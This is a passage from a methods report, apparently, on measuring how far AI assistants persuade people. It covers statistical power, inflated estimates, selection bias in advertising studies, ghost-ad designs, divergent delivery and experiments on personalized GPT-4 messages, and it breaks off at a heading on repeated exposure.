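An extreme case comes from A/B testing, in which a website randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a page. In *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) examine a published test in which a new page raised conversions (visits in which people did what the site wanted) by 337%. The result was statistically significant but rested on 157 visitors and 15 conversions. They estimate that the test had about 3% power, and report that they never saw an improvement near that size in tens of thousands of tests at Airbnb, Booking, Amazon and Microsoft.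 Even if a third of proposed changes to websites worked, 63% of the significant improvements found at that power would come from changes that did nothing.

Replications with much larger samples tend to find much smaller effects. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports eight tests of popular design changes, such as rounded buttons, with a median of 2.4 million users per test. All eight effects were substantially smaller than earlier tests had suggested. Two were significant in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction. The researchers think many of the earlier tests had less than 50% power.

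An exaggerated estimate also makes the next study too small if researchers use it to choose the sample size. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) gives the example of an early trial in which a drug seems to reduce the rate of a bad outcome by 35%, when the true reduction is 8%. The researchers recruit 500 patients for a second trial, which would be enough to detect a 35% reduction, but detecting an 8% reduction would take roughly 27 times as many. The second trial fails, and people conclude that the first result didn't replicate, although the drug has a small effect.

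A study designed for high power will have less power than planned if the original effect estimate is too large. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) calculates that replication projects with sample sizes chosen to give 92% power, taking the original estimates as true, should expect to confirm only 57% of findings in economics and 53% in psychology. Researchers planning a study of AI persuasion in everyday use could make a similar mistake if they used the effect of a paid nine-minute conversation to predict the effect of passing remarks, even if the first effect was measured accurately.

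### What makes an estimate more precise, and what it costs

Recruiting more people reduces the standard error, but halving it takes four times as many people. Collecting more information about each person is often cheaper. Studies usually adjust for people's first rating, which already removes much of the variation between them.

Several earlier ratings predict a person's later rating better than one does, because any single answer partly reflects mood or a careless click. Suppose two ratings by the same person, taken weeks apart, have a correlation of 0.7, and only random error in each answer keeps it below 1. One earlier rating then gives an R² of 0.49, three give 0.61 and six give 0.65, and adding more can't raise it above 0.70. For an effect of 0.034 SD, the required sample falls from 13,600 people per arm with no earlier ratings to about 6,900 with one, 5,300 with three and 4,700 with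 six. The first rating therefore reduces the sample far more than any later one. Velez and colleagues used six earlier measures and several other facts about each participant, and their standard error implies an R² of roughly 0.8.

Each extra survey cost $2 per person in that experiment, and some people drop out between surveys. Repeated questions about one policy can also make people think harder about it or reveal what the study is about. Researchers can hide the question among others, as Velez and colleagues did, but then every survey takes longer. Sales are harder to predict than opinions. In Lewis and Rao's data, past purchases explained at most 40% of the variation in sales.

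Blocking uses the same kind of information before the experiment starts. Researchers sort participants into small groups with similar opinions and habits, then randomize within each group, so that the arms can't differ much by chance. This helps most in small experiments, since large arms rarely differ much, and it adds little if the analysis adjusts for the same information. It also requires researchers to recruit and survey people before assigning anyone. Velez and colleagues set aside 36 eligible people who did not fill a complete block.

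Splitting people evenly between the treatment and control groups also makes small effects easier to detect. The retailer in the experiment with nearly 1.6 million customers put 81% of them in the treatment group and 19% in the control group, a split that requires about 62% more people than an even one for the same precision. But an even split means withholding a possibly profitable advertisement from half the audience. According to Lewis and colleagues, the retailer agreed to an even split in a follow-up study. The researchers also showed the control group an unrelated advertisement, which let them identify who would have seen the retailer's and leave everyone else out of the analysis. After also adjusting for two years of earlier purchases, they again found an increase of about 5%, which was now statistically significant, although the confidence interval was still wide.

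A message usually has the most effect on outcomes closely related to it. A chatbot that argues for free buses will probably change beliefs about the cost of buses more than it changes votes for mayor. Even with millions of users, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues could not measure effects on revenue in a reasonable time, so they counted clicks and items added to shopping carts. But outcomes that are easier to measure may not reflect the one that matters. In the retailer's first study, 93% of the increase in sales happened in physical stores, and an estimated 78% came from people who never clicked on an advertisement. In the petition experiments with chatbots, opinion change was also a poor guide to signatures.

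Small effects are also harder to detect when researchers reduce each rating to a yes or no. In the free-bus example, they could count the residents who rate free buses above 50 instead of averaging the ratings. The result would be easier to explain to a politician, but the study would need about 57% more people, because the count treats a rating of 51 the same as a rating of 100.

Researchers can also make the treatment stronger. One retailer in Lewis and Rao's study spent 11 cents per person on one campaign and 39 cents on a later one. The standard error for sales barely changed, from 21.5 cents to 19, but the standard error for the return on investment fell from 57 percentage points to 15 because the firm spent much more per person. In a persuasion study, researchers could lengthen the conversation or have the chatbot argue more forcefully. This is easy and effective, but it measures the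 effect of a treatment that ordinary users may never receive.

Pooling combines many comparisons into one average. *Multibrand geographic experiments* (2016) shows that testing 30 brands together gives a standard error for their average return about 5.5 times smaller than a single brand's, while the estimates for individual brands remain imprecise. Similarly, a persuasion experiment that covers hundreds of issues can measure a chatbot's average effect well but still give imprecise estimates for each issue. If journals mostly publish significant findings, pooling many small published studies will also produce an average that is precise but too high.

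## Finding out what exposure caused: control groups and selection

A large sample makes an estimate precise without making the comparison fair. A company with millions of users could compare the opinions of people who often discuss politics with its assistant and people who never do, and the standard error would be tiny. But the two groups probably held different opinions before they used the assistant.

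Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users in the city that is considering free buses. The 200 who ride the bus regularly rate the idea 70 out of 100 on average, and the other 800 rate it 45. The assistant speaks in favor of free buses when someone asks how to get around town. 150 of the riders and 100 of the others ask, and the assistant's remarks change nobody's mind. The 250 people who heard them will still average 60, and the 750 who didn't will average about 47. A researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that the assistant had raised support by about 13 points.

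These 13 points are selection bias, the part of a difference between exposed and unexposed people that existed before the exposure. The researcher could remove it by comparing riders only with riders and non-riders only with non-riders. Statistical adjustment does the same with many characteristics at once. Both methods work in this example because riding the bus is the only trait that affects both who hears the remarks and what they think of the policy. In real life, someone might ask about bus routes because they have decided to sell their car, and the researcher can't adjust for that decision if the company has no record of it.

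### How far adjusted estimates fall from the truth

Advertising researchers have checked adjustment against randomized experiments. They set aside an experiment's control group, estimate the effect by comparing exposed and unexposed people in the treatment group, as a firm without an experiment would have to, and then compare that estimate with the experimental result. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) did this for 15 Facebook campaigns from 2015, each with 2 million to 140 million users.

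People who see a Facebook advertisement differ from people who don't for several reasons. They have to be on Facebook to see it, and people who spend more time online also buy more online. Facebook's delivery system learns which users are likely to buy and shows them the advertisement more often. Other companies may outbid the advertiser for certain users, such as mothers, who then rarely see its advertisement. An AI assistant could create similar differences. Heavy users give it more chances to raise a subject, and a system that learned who responds well could raise the subject with those people more often.

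The table shows lift for four of the campaigns, which is the percentage by which the advertising raised purchases among people who saw it. The adjusted estimates come from several methods and sets of data, ranging from age and gender alone to detailed records of Facebook activity.

| Campaign | Share of treatment group exposed | Lift, exposed against unexposed | Adjusted estimates of lift | Lift in the experiment |
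|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 76% | 119% | 49% to 116% | 30% |
| Study 4 | 37% | 216% | 37% to 222% | 73% |
| Study 9 | 6.6% | about 3,950% | 1,306% to 3,414% | 2.4% |
| Study 15 | 81% | 25% | −14% to 26% | 2.4% |

Gordon and colleagues report the unadjusted comparisons as ratios. Their figure of 316% for Study 4 means that exposed users bought at 3.16 times the rate of unexposed users, which is a lift of 216%.

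With the richest data, most methods came fairly close to the experimental result in Study 4. In Study 9, they were all off by a factor of more than 500, and in Study 15 most of them implied that the advertising had reduced purchases. In seven of the 14 campaigns that measured purchases, the adjusted estimates were consistently wrong by more than a factor of three. A firm without an experiment cannot tell whether its own estimates are about as accurate as those in Study 4 or as far off as those in Study 9.

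Better data might help, so Gordon and colleagues calculated how informative a missing variable would have to be to correct each estimate. In Study 4, a variable that explained as little as their census data would be enough. In Study 9, it would need five to ten times the explanatory power of all the variables they had combined.

*Close Enough?* repeats the exercise with 663 experiments, more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, and two newer methods. Propensity score matching estimates each person's chance of seeing the advertisement and compares exposed and unexposed people with similar chances. Double machine learning also predicts how likely each person is to buy, and uses both predictions to correct the comparison. For purchases, the median lift was 5% in the experiments, 24% with double machine learning and 64% with matching. For early steps such as viewing a web page, it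 was 29%, 83% and 173%, respectively.

Both methods usually improved on the raw comparison, but not by enough. Double machine learning removed at least four fifths of the selection bias in only 20% to 42% of cases, depending on the outcome. *Close Enough?* attributes this more to the data than to the methods. Facebook holds an auction each time it has space for an advertisement, and a correct adjustment would need the information that decided each auction. Platforms typically don't keep this information, because records of billions of auctions a day would take an immense amount of storage.

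An AI company may have one advantage over Facebook, because it can save the conversation that led its assistant to raise a subject. But the transcript won't necessarily show why the person started the conversation or what they already thought. The advertising results are a good reason to distrust adjusted estimates for chatbots until someone compares those estimates with experimental results.

Most firms measure the effects of advertising without experiments, according to *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019). One attraction is that firms don't have to withhold ads from potential customers.

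### The effect of assignment and the effect of exposure

A randomized experiment avoids selection bias by comparing everyone assigned to the treatment group with everyone assigned to the control group, whether or not they encountered the message. The difference in their average outcomes is the intent-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being assigned to treatment. The effect on the exposed, which statisticians call the complier average causal effect, is the average effect on people who encountered the message because of their assignment.

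The second effect can be calculated from the first. Some people would encounter the message in either group, and some would encounter it in neither. Assignment makes no difference to these people, so their average effect is zero. The whole intent-to-treat effect must come from people who encounter the message only if they are in the treatment group. If they make up a share c of all participants, then

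intent-to-treat effect = c × effect on the exposed.

Researchers can't tell exactly who these people are, but they can work out how many there are. The exposure rate in the treatment group counts them together with everyone who would have encountered the message anyway. The exposure rate in the control group counts only the people who encounter it anyway. The difference between the two rates is c, so

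effect on the exposed = intent-to-treat effect ÷ (exposure rate in treatment group − exposure rate in control group).

Suppose the city's assistant has 10,000 users, and researchers randomly give half of them a version that argues for free buses when travel comes up. The argument reaches 30% of the treatment group and 5% of the control group, who hear it because they ask the assistant for the case for free buses. Support averages 51.5 in the treatment group and 50.5 in the control group. The intent-to-treat effect is 1 point, and the effect on the exposed is 1 ÷ (0.30 − 0.05) = 4 points.

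Dividing by 0.25 also makes the standard error four times as large, so the estimated effect on the exposed is no easier to distinguish from zero than the intent-to-treat effect. With a standard deviation of 25, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 1.98 points for the intent-to-treat effect and from about 0.1 to 7.9 points for the effect on the exposed.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

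- Assignment is random.
- Assignment changes opinions only through exposure. This would fail if the instruction to argue for buses also made the assistant friendlier in other conversations.
- One person's assignment doesn't affect anyone else. This would fail if users in the treatment group repeated the argument to friends in the control group.
- Nobody hears the argument only because they are in the control group.

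The estimate also depends on how researchers define exposure. If they count only full arguments, but passing remarks also change minds, the formula will assign the effect of those remarks to too few people and overstate the effect on the exposed.

In Study 4, 0.045% of the treatment group and 0.033% of the control group made a purchase, an intent-to-treat effect of 0.012 percentage points. No one in the control group saw the advertisement, so dividing this effect by the 37% of the treatment group who did see it gives the effect on exposed users, which is 0.033 points when calculated from unrounded figures. Since 0.079% of exposed users bought something, about 0.046% would have done so without the advertisement. Only 0.025% of the unexposed users in the treatment group made a purchase, so the people who saw the advertisement were already nearly twice as likely to buy.

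The 4-point effect in the bus example likewise applies only to people who heard the argument because of their assignment. Users who never ask about travel might react differently if the assistant raised the subject.

### Finding the people who would have been exposed

People who never encounter a message are not affected by it, but their opinions still vary, which makes the intent-to-treat effect harder to detect. In the earlier example of an argument that reaches only one person in ten, the study needed about 12,100 people per arm. It would need only about 1,200 per arm if researchers could compare only the people the argument reached with those in the control group it would have reached. Those people are hard to identify in the control group because, by design, nobody in it has encountered the argument.

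Advertisers used to identify the people in the control group who would have seen their advertisement by showing that group an unrelated one, as the North American retailer did in its follow-up study. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) explains why this fails on modern platforms. In its example, a maker of expensive shoes uses an advertisement for rescuing sea turtles as its control. The platform learns to show the shoe advertisement to people who like fashion and the turtle advertisement to people who like nature, so the two audiences are no longer comparable. The firm also has to pay for the turtle advertisements.

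Their alternative is to log "ghost ads." When a user in the control group comes online, the platform works out whether the shoe advertisement would have won the auction. If so, it records this and shows whatever would have appeared without the shoe campaign. The researchers can then compare these users with those who saw the advertisement.

On Google's display network, a website can reject an advertisement after it wins the auction. Johnson and colleagues therefore run a simulated auction for both groups and compare everyone predicted to see the advertisement, whether or not they did. They then divide the difference between the groups by the share of predicted viewers in the treatment group who actually saw the advertisement, which was 99.9% in their test. Comparing actual viewers in one group with predicted viewers in the other would bring back selection bias.

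In the test, a sporting goods retailer spent $30,500 on ads to recent visitors to its website. The experiment included 566,377 people whom the system predicted would see an ad. Sales rose by 10.8%. Depending on the outcome, the variance of the estimates was 5.9 to 16.4 times lower than with the intent-to-treat method, so the older method would have needed roughly 6 to 16 times as many people for the same precision. Part of this gain came from ignoring purchases made before a person's first predicted exposure, since the ads couldn't have caused them.

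Only the first logged exposure is fully comparable between the groups. After that, the ads change what people do, and the platform reacts to their behavior. The retailer's campaign, for example, stopped showing ads to anyone who made a purchase. People in the treatment group who saw ten ads may therefore differ from people in the control group with ten ghost ads, and comparing them wouldn't show the effect of ten exposures. Researchers would have to randomize the number of exposures to measure that effect.

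### Logging what an assistant would have said

A chatbot experiment could use the same method. Before each reply in both groups, a separate program would use the conversation so far to predict whether the persuasive version of the assistant would bring up free buses at that point, and record the prediction. When the prediction was yes, the assistant would make its argument in the treatment group and reply as usual in the control group. Researchers would then compare the two groups, including only people who had at least one yes prediction.

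The program would have to decide in the same way for both groups, without knowing which group the person was in. It would also make mistakes, partly because a language model may raise a subject on one run and not on the next. Researchers could correct for this as Johnson and colleagues do, by comparing outcomes between the two groups among people with a predicted opening, then dividing the difference by the difference in how often the argument appeared. But if the program missed many openings, the result would describe only the people it had identified. Researchers can also reconstruct openings later by replaying saved conversations, as Velez and colleagues did in their eight-week experiment.

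Again, only the first opening would be fully comparable, because once the assistant has argued for free buses, the person may ask more about them or avoid the subject, and an assistant with a memory may carry the discussion into later conversations. Researchers can still use the log to study months of contact by following everyone from their first opening onward and comparing the groups' later opinions. But they can't sort people by how many openings came afterwards and treat those groups as randomly assigned.

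### When an algorithm chooses the audience

Many experiments compare two messages rather than a message with no message. On an advertising platform, an A/B test randomly assigns each user to be eligible for one of two advertisements. The delivery algorithm then decides which eligible users see their assigned advertisement, and it may choose different kinds of people for each. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) calls this divergent delivery. The results then combine the effect of the content with the effect of the audience.

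When researchers tested recruitment advertisements for the City of Detroit on Facebook and Instagram, the platform's algorithm showed different advertisements to different mixes of people. The advertisements reached 96,150 people. Women made up 52.2% of the people shown advertisements for domestic violence officers, which pictured mostly women, but 47.4% of those shown advertisements with a male patrol officer in the foreground. Researchers could correct for this small difference in gender, but the algorithm also uses information that the platform doesn't share with advertisers, which researchers can't correct for.

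Divergent delivery can make the worse advertisement look better. In a hypothetical example, Braun and Schwartz divide an audience into "Poets" and "Quants." Advertisement A works better than B for both groups, but the algorithm shows B mostly to Quants, who respond strongly to either advertisement.

| | Advertisement A | Advertisement B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on Poets | 12 | 8 |
| Effect on Quants | 31 | 29 |
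| Share of Quants among people who see it | 42% | 74% |
| Average effect in the test | 20 | 24 |
| Average effect if both audiences were 57% Quants | 23 | 20 |

Giving each advertisement its own control group doesn't solve this. It would correctly measure each advertisement's effect on its own audience, but the two audiences would still differ.

In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) examined 181,890 A/B tests on Meta's platforms and found that divergent delivery is common. They compared the audiences within each test on 86 characteristics, and 22% of the differences exceeded 0.2 SD, compared with only 0.16% in 3,204 lift studies. Lift studies avoid the problem because the algorithm selects people the same way in both groups and withholds the advertisement from the control group at the last moment.

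Burtch and colleagues, four of whom work for Meta at least part-time, argue that divergent delivery is intentional and useful. An advertiser choosing between two campaigns wants to know how each will perform with the audience the algorithm finds for it. This is reasonable, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which message is more persuasive. *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* (Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues, 2025) reports that marketing researchers increasingly rely on these platforms' A/B tests. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) objects mainly to presenting the results as if the audiences had been balanced.

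Advertisers can reduce the imbalance by giving both advertisements identical settings for budget, bidding, targeting and placement. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance in tests set up this way, but they had only three such tests in their main sample and 17 more over two years. Braun and Schwartz warn that audiences can match on every characteristic researchers check and still differ on others. Burtch and colleagues partly address this by checking 72 numbers that Meta's system uses to describe each user. They don't claim that identical settings always eliminate the imbalance.

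An assistant that personalizes its arguments creates divergent delivery by design. Suppose it tells people who worry about money that free buses save them fares, and tells people who care about the climate that buses cut emissions. If the second group changes its mind more, the climate argument may be better, or people who care about the climate may be easier to persuade about buses. Personalization could also change when the assistant raises the subject. If it waits until a person seems receptive, its conversations about buses would go better than a generic assistant's, even if both used the same words.

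To isolate the effect of the words, researchers could have the assistant first identify an opening, then choose at random between a personalized argument and a generic one. Both arguments would reach the same mix of people at the same kind of moment, at least the first time. To measure the whole system, including its choice of whom to approach and when, they would randomly assign users to a personalized or a generic assistant and compare everyone in the two groups, including users to whom the assistant never mentioned buses.

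## Measuring what personalization adds

Researchers call a message personalized whether it draws only on someone's age or on a year of their conversations, which is one reason their results seem to conflict.

### Five kinds of personalization

| Kind | What the system does | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic targeting | Writes for someone of a certain age, gender or party | A short questionnaire or a voter database |
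| Matching to personality or values | Writes a lively advertisement for an extravert, or stresses loyalty to someone who values it | A psychological questionnaire, or a guess based on posts and likes |
| Answering stated reasons | Responds to the person's own explanation of their view | Their opinion on the issue and a few sentences about why they hold it |
| Choosing the best message for each group | Sends each group the message that worked best on similar people | An earlier experiment that tried every message on every group |
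| Memory of earlier conversations | Uses what the person said before and how they reacted | Saved conversations, ideally with a record of what persuaded them |

If someone has said why they oppose free buses, a model doesn't have to infer the reason from their age and party. A memory can also hold information about how a person responds to persuasion. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system for selling insurance that stores a summary of each conversation, an estimate of how persuadable the customer is, a record of how well each persuasion strategy has worked, and a history of concessions.

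### The right comparison

Suppose half the residents of the city considering free buses care most about money and the other half about the climate. Telling people that free buses save them fares moves the first group 8 points and the second group 4. Telling them that buses cut emissions moves the first group 4 points and the second group 6.

| Who gets which argument | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|
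| Everyone gets the argument that suits them | 7 |
| Everyone gets the fares argument | 6 |
| Everyone gets one of the two at random | 5.5 |
| Everyone gets the emissions argument | 5 |
| Everyone gets the argument meant for the other group | 4 |

The personalized campaign is 7 points better than no campaign, but sending everyone the fares argument would have gained 6 of those points. Personalization therefore adds 1 point. A researcher who compared the personalized campaign with a random argument would report a gain of 1.5 points, and one who compared it with the wrong argument would report 3. The researcher has to compare the personalized message with the best generic one to find out whether the personal data was worth collecting.

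Personalization helps here only because different arguments work best for the two groups. If the fares argument had been better for both, personalization would have added nothing, however much the city knew about its residents. The gain also depends on accurate data. If the city sends the wrong argument to a share q of each group, the average effect is 7 − 3q, so when q exceeds one third, sending everyone the fares argument works better.

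Some studies of personalized messages don't compare them with persuasive messages that aren't personalized, so they can't isolate what personalization adds. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), every persuasive text is personalized and only the neutral control text is not. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked 400 people to choose between advertisements tailored to personality traits by an AI and by human experts. Participants chose the AI's advertisements 51.1% of the time, which suggests that AI can tailor advertisements about as well as experts but doesn't show whether tailoring helps.

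### Messages tailored to the wrong person

A personalized message might beat a generic one for reasons that have nothing to do with the recipient. For example, a model told to write for a young, religious woman may write more vividly than a model told to write for anybody. Researchers can check this with false personalization, which gives people a message tailored to someone else. If the mismatched message works as well as an accurately tailored one, the personal details didn't matter. Researchers also need to test a generic message, because a mismatched message may work less well than a generic one.

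*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested all three kinds of message in two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant saw six short posts for cancer research charities, three written by GPT-4.5 and three by people, and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Each set of three had a generic post, a post tailored to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and a post tailored to someone with the opposite traits. For an older, religious, right-leaning man, that last post would be one written for a young, nonreligious, left-leaning woman.

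In the first experiment, personalized posts raised no more than generic ones, and falsely personalized posts raised less. In the second, participants gave an average of 13.7% of the bonus to each personalized post, 11.1% to each generic one and 11.0% to each falsely personalized one. The gain over generic posts was statistically significant but amounted to about a quarter of a cent per post. Participants divided a fixed sum among posts on a single page, so some of the gain probably came at the expense of the other charities.

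Both experiments used the same AI posts but different human writers. In the first, people with academic training in behavioral science wrote for every group, while in the second, members of the public wrote for their own group. Caffier and colleagues think this closer match between writer and reader explains the gain. If so, much of the gain may be due to the human writers, although the experiment did not detect a difference in the effect of personalization between human and AI posts. Participants in the second experiment rated the AI's personalized posts 4.93 out of 7 for persuasiveness and its generic posts 4.94.

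A false version would also help test newer kinds of data. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue with 24 people in virtual reality, sometimes while receiving their heart rate and pupil size from the headset. When the chatbot received these signals, people moved an extra 0.57 points toward its position on a seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). But only the version with signals was instructed to infer the person's state and adjust its tone, and it also asked fewer questions. Giving the chatbot the same instructions and another person's heart rate would show whether the signals themselves made a difference.

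### Personality and values

Much of the evidence favoring personalization comes from messages matched to personality. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven studies with 1,788 participants, using messages written by GPT-3 and an early version of ChatGPT. Of the 33 effects tested, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Most of the tests examined whether people preferred messages matched to their personality, such as whether extraverts preferred an iPhone advertisement written for extraverts. The researchers acknowledge that such a preference could arise because the matched advertisement is unusually good or because the mismatched one is unusually bad.

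Only their last study compared personalized advertisements with generic ones. Its 297 participants had taken a personality test months earlier, and ChatGPT wrote advertisements for each person's most pronounced trait. People who saw the personalized advertisement for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw a generic one. For Nike sneakers the difference was about $5, which could be due to chance. The study did not measure purchases. The generic advertisements were also a weak baseline, because ChatGPT wrote five from a one-line instruction and each participant saw one at random.

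Other favorable studies asked people how persuasive a message seemed. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), participants' openness to new experiences helped predict which real Facebook ads they would find persuasive. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* that political ads matched to personality kept their advantage when a pop-up warned people about the targeting.

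Such ratings are a poor guide to persuasion. In the study by Matz and colleagues where each person saw only one advertisement per topic, matched messages received higher ratings but did not measurably increase what people were willing to pay or donate.

### Demographic details

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person on social and political questions for about ten minutes. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, participants had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more strongly with their opponent after the debate. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* cites this figure as evidence of a consensus that personalization is decisive.

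When the odds are 81.2% higher, the number of people who reach a given level of agreement rises by less than 81.2%. Suppose 50 out of 100 people reach that level after debating a human. The odds are then 50 to 50, or 1 to 1. Raising them by 81.2% gives 1.81 to 1, which is about 64 people out of 100. If only 20 people had reached that level, the same increase would give about 31.

The figure also compares GPT-4 with a human who had no personal information, so it combines the effects of replacing the human and supplying the six facts. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than the human's, a difference that could be due to chance. Dividing the two odds ratios, 1.812 by 1.219, gives a 48.7% increase from adding the facts. The original article reported this increase as statistically significant, but an *Author Correction* (2026) published in September identified a calculation error.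 The corrected confidence interval runs from −2.9% to 127.6%. If 50 in 100 people would have reached a certain level of agreement with GPT-4 without the facts, anywhere from 49 to 69 could have reached it with them.

With 150 debates of each kind, the study was too small to settle the question. Without adjustment for earlier opinions, the smallest difference it could reliably detect between the two versions of GPT-4 was about 0.32 SD, nearly as large as the whole effect of the open conversation in the experiment by Velez and colleagues.

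In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) ran a much larger test with 8,587 Americans. GPT-4 wrote each person a message of about 200 words on one of four issues, using either no personal information, correct information about them or incorrect information. The table shows how far each kind of message moved opinion, in percentage points, compared with no message.

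| Issue | Generic | Accurately targeted | Falsely targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On NATO, accurately targeted messages did much better than falsely targeted ones, but the generic message did better than both. Comparing only the two targeted groups would have made targeting seem to work. The average difference between accurately targeted and generic messages could be due to chance. Its P value implies a confidence interval from roughly −3.6 to 0.9 points, so a small gain from targeting remains possible but a large one is unlikely. Giving GPT-4 nine facts about a person instead of one made no measurable difference.

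Two psychologists, Teeny and Matz, objected that GPT-4 had barely personalized the messages and that demographic facts are a worse basis for personalization than psychological traits. Hackenburg and Margetts accept the first point in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They answer the second by noting that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns actually have this information. They also measured attitude change, which several studies on the other side did not. Neither side claims that personalization can never work. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest in their original article that GPT-4 may have misjudged what different groups believe, or written for a stereotype of each group.

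*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also used GPT-4 to argue against people's views, in two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration (1,862 people) and one on teaching in schools (1,819 people). Messages tailored to the person's traits and beliefs persuaded about as well as generic ones. Across the different kinds of message, effects were mostly between 2.5 and 4 points. The researchers estimate that they could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points, so they could have missed a 20% gain on a 3-point effect, which would be only 0.6 points. An analysis of the texts found that the tailored messages differed in presentation but made largely the same core arguments, which may explain why tailoring made little measurable difference.

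### The dispute over microtargeting

Before language models could write a new message for each person, campaigns had to choose from messages they already had. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of personalization by testing messages in advance and using the results to predict which would work best for whom. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they then randomly assigned more than 5,000 people to the message predicted to work best for them, a random message from the same set, the single message that had done best overall, or a control group.

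Targeting beat the single best message on one issue, immigration, but the benefit varied between policies and was smaller in a second experiment. MIT News reports that targeting people on one attribute worked as well as targeting them on several. David Rand, one of the researchers, concluded that "we didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works." Carrella and colleagues call its benefits "well-established." They disagree partly because Rand uses "microtargeting" only for targeting on many attributes at once, so he doesn't count a gain from sending different messages to two broad groups as evidence that it works.

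*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) argues that studies often miss the effects of targeted campaigns because they report averages over everyone. This is a fair criticism of studies that send everyone the same message, since opposite effects on different groups can average to zero. It applies less to Hackenburg and Margetts, because a personalized message that successfully exploits the differences between people will have a higher average effect than a generic one.

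### Stated reasons and newer models

The experiments with GPT-3 and GPT-4 describe models that developers have long since replaced. Hackenburg and colleagues included newer ones, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, in their large 2025 experiments and tried three ways of using personal information:

- They gave the chatbot the participant's initial rating of the policy and written explanation of it.
- They trained models on conversations labeled with this information and nine demographic and political facts.
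- They gave the same information to the model that predicted which of the chatbot's draft replies would persuade best.

Together, the three methods added 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), about 5% of the average effect of a conversation. No method added more than a point in any experiment. Telling the chatbot to use plenty of facts added more than five times as much as personalization did.

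Knowing someone's reasons in advance helps so little because a generic chatbot soon learns them too, as people explain themselves when they argue. By the third turn, a resident has probably said that free buses would raise taxes, and both versions of the chatbot can answer that objection. The profile only lets one version answer it sooner. A profile should in principle help a one-way message more, because the message can't adapt to what people say. Hackenburg and Margetts had expected the opposite, that personalization might have larger benefits in conversation. To find out which is right, researchers would have to vary both the profile and the chatbot's ability to respond to what people say.

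Better models won't necessarily gain more from personalization. They may use personal details more skillfully, but they also write better generic arguments, and the gain is how much more persuasive the personalized arguments are than the generic ones. GPT-4.5 wrote the AI posts in the donation study, where any benefit from personalization was small and inconsistent. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 0.43-point figure should not be treated as an upper limit.

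### Would months of history make a difference?

None of these experiments gave a model months of conversations with the person it was trying to persuade. Argyle and colleagues suggest that some hard-to-obtain information might be more useful than the traits they tested, and an assistant may well come across it. Someone might mention that their sister drives a bus, or that they once lost a job because they couldn't afford the fare. Such a fact could change which argument is best, while knowing that the person is 45 and votes Democratic might not.

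The finding that nine facts work no better than one is weak evidence against this argument. The nine facts were of the same general kind, and GPT-4 may have used them badly. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT a whole personality profile, it wrote one sentence for each trait. The small gain from stated reasons is stronger evidence, because those reasons are among the most relevant things a memory could contain about an issue.

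An assistant might also learn from experience which arguments work on a particular person, but this would be slow. Suppose it asked the person for a 0–100 rating before and after every conversation, and that ratings had the same spread as in the free-bus example, a standard deviation of 25, with a correlation of 0.7 between two ratings by the same person. Random error in the two answers would give the measured change a standard deviation of about 19 points. If one style of argument moved this person 6 points and another moved them 8, the assistant would need nearly 1,500 conversations in each style to detect the difference with 80% power. At ten conversations a week, that would take more than five years.

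A real assistant doesn't get such ratings, but it may get clearer signals, such as a purchase, and it can learn from millions of other people. Hackenburg and colleagues' third method also learned from many people, and it too added less than a point, but it had no record of how the same person had reacted before.

Long histories also contain mistakes and outdated information. If someone has sold their car since they last discussed traffic, an argument aimed at drivers is false personalization. An assistant that relies too heavily on its memory could do worse than one with no memory.

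Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues tested personalization based on earlier conversations, but over five days rather than months. The missing experiment would recruit people who have used an assistant for a long time and have it argue with them about an issue, with its memory of them randomly switched on or off. Both groups would be equally familiar with the assistant, so a difference in opinion change would show what the stored history added to that conversation.

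## How the effect changes with repetition

An assistant that remembers people can also raise the same subject with them again. A response curve, f(n), gives the total effect of n such conversations, or exposures, so the nth exposure adds f(n) − f(n − 1).

### Four possible curves

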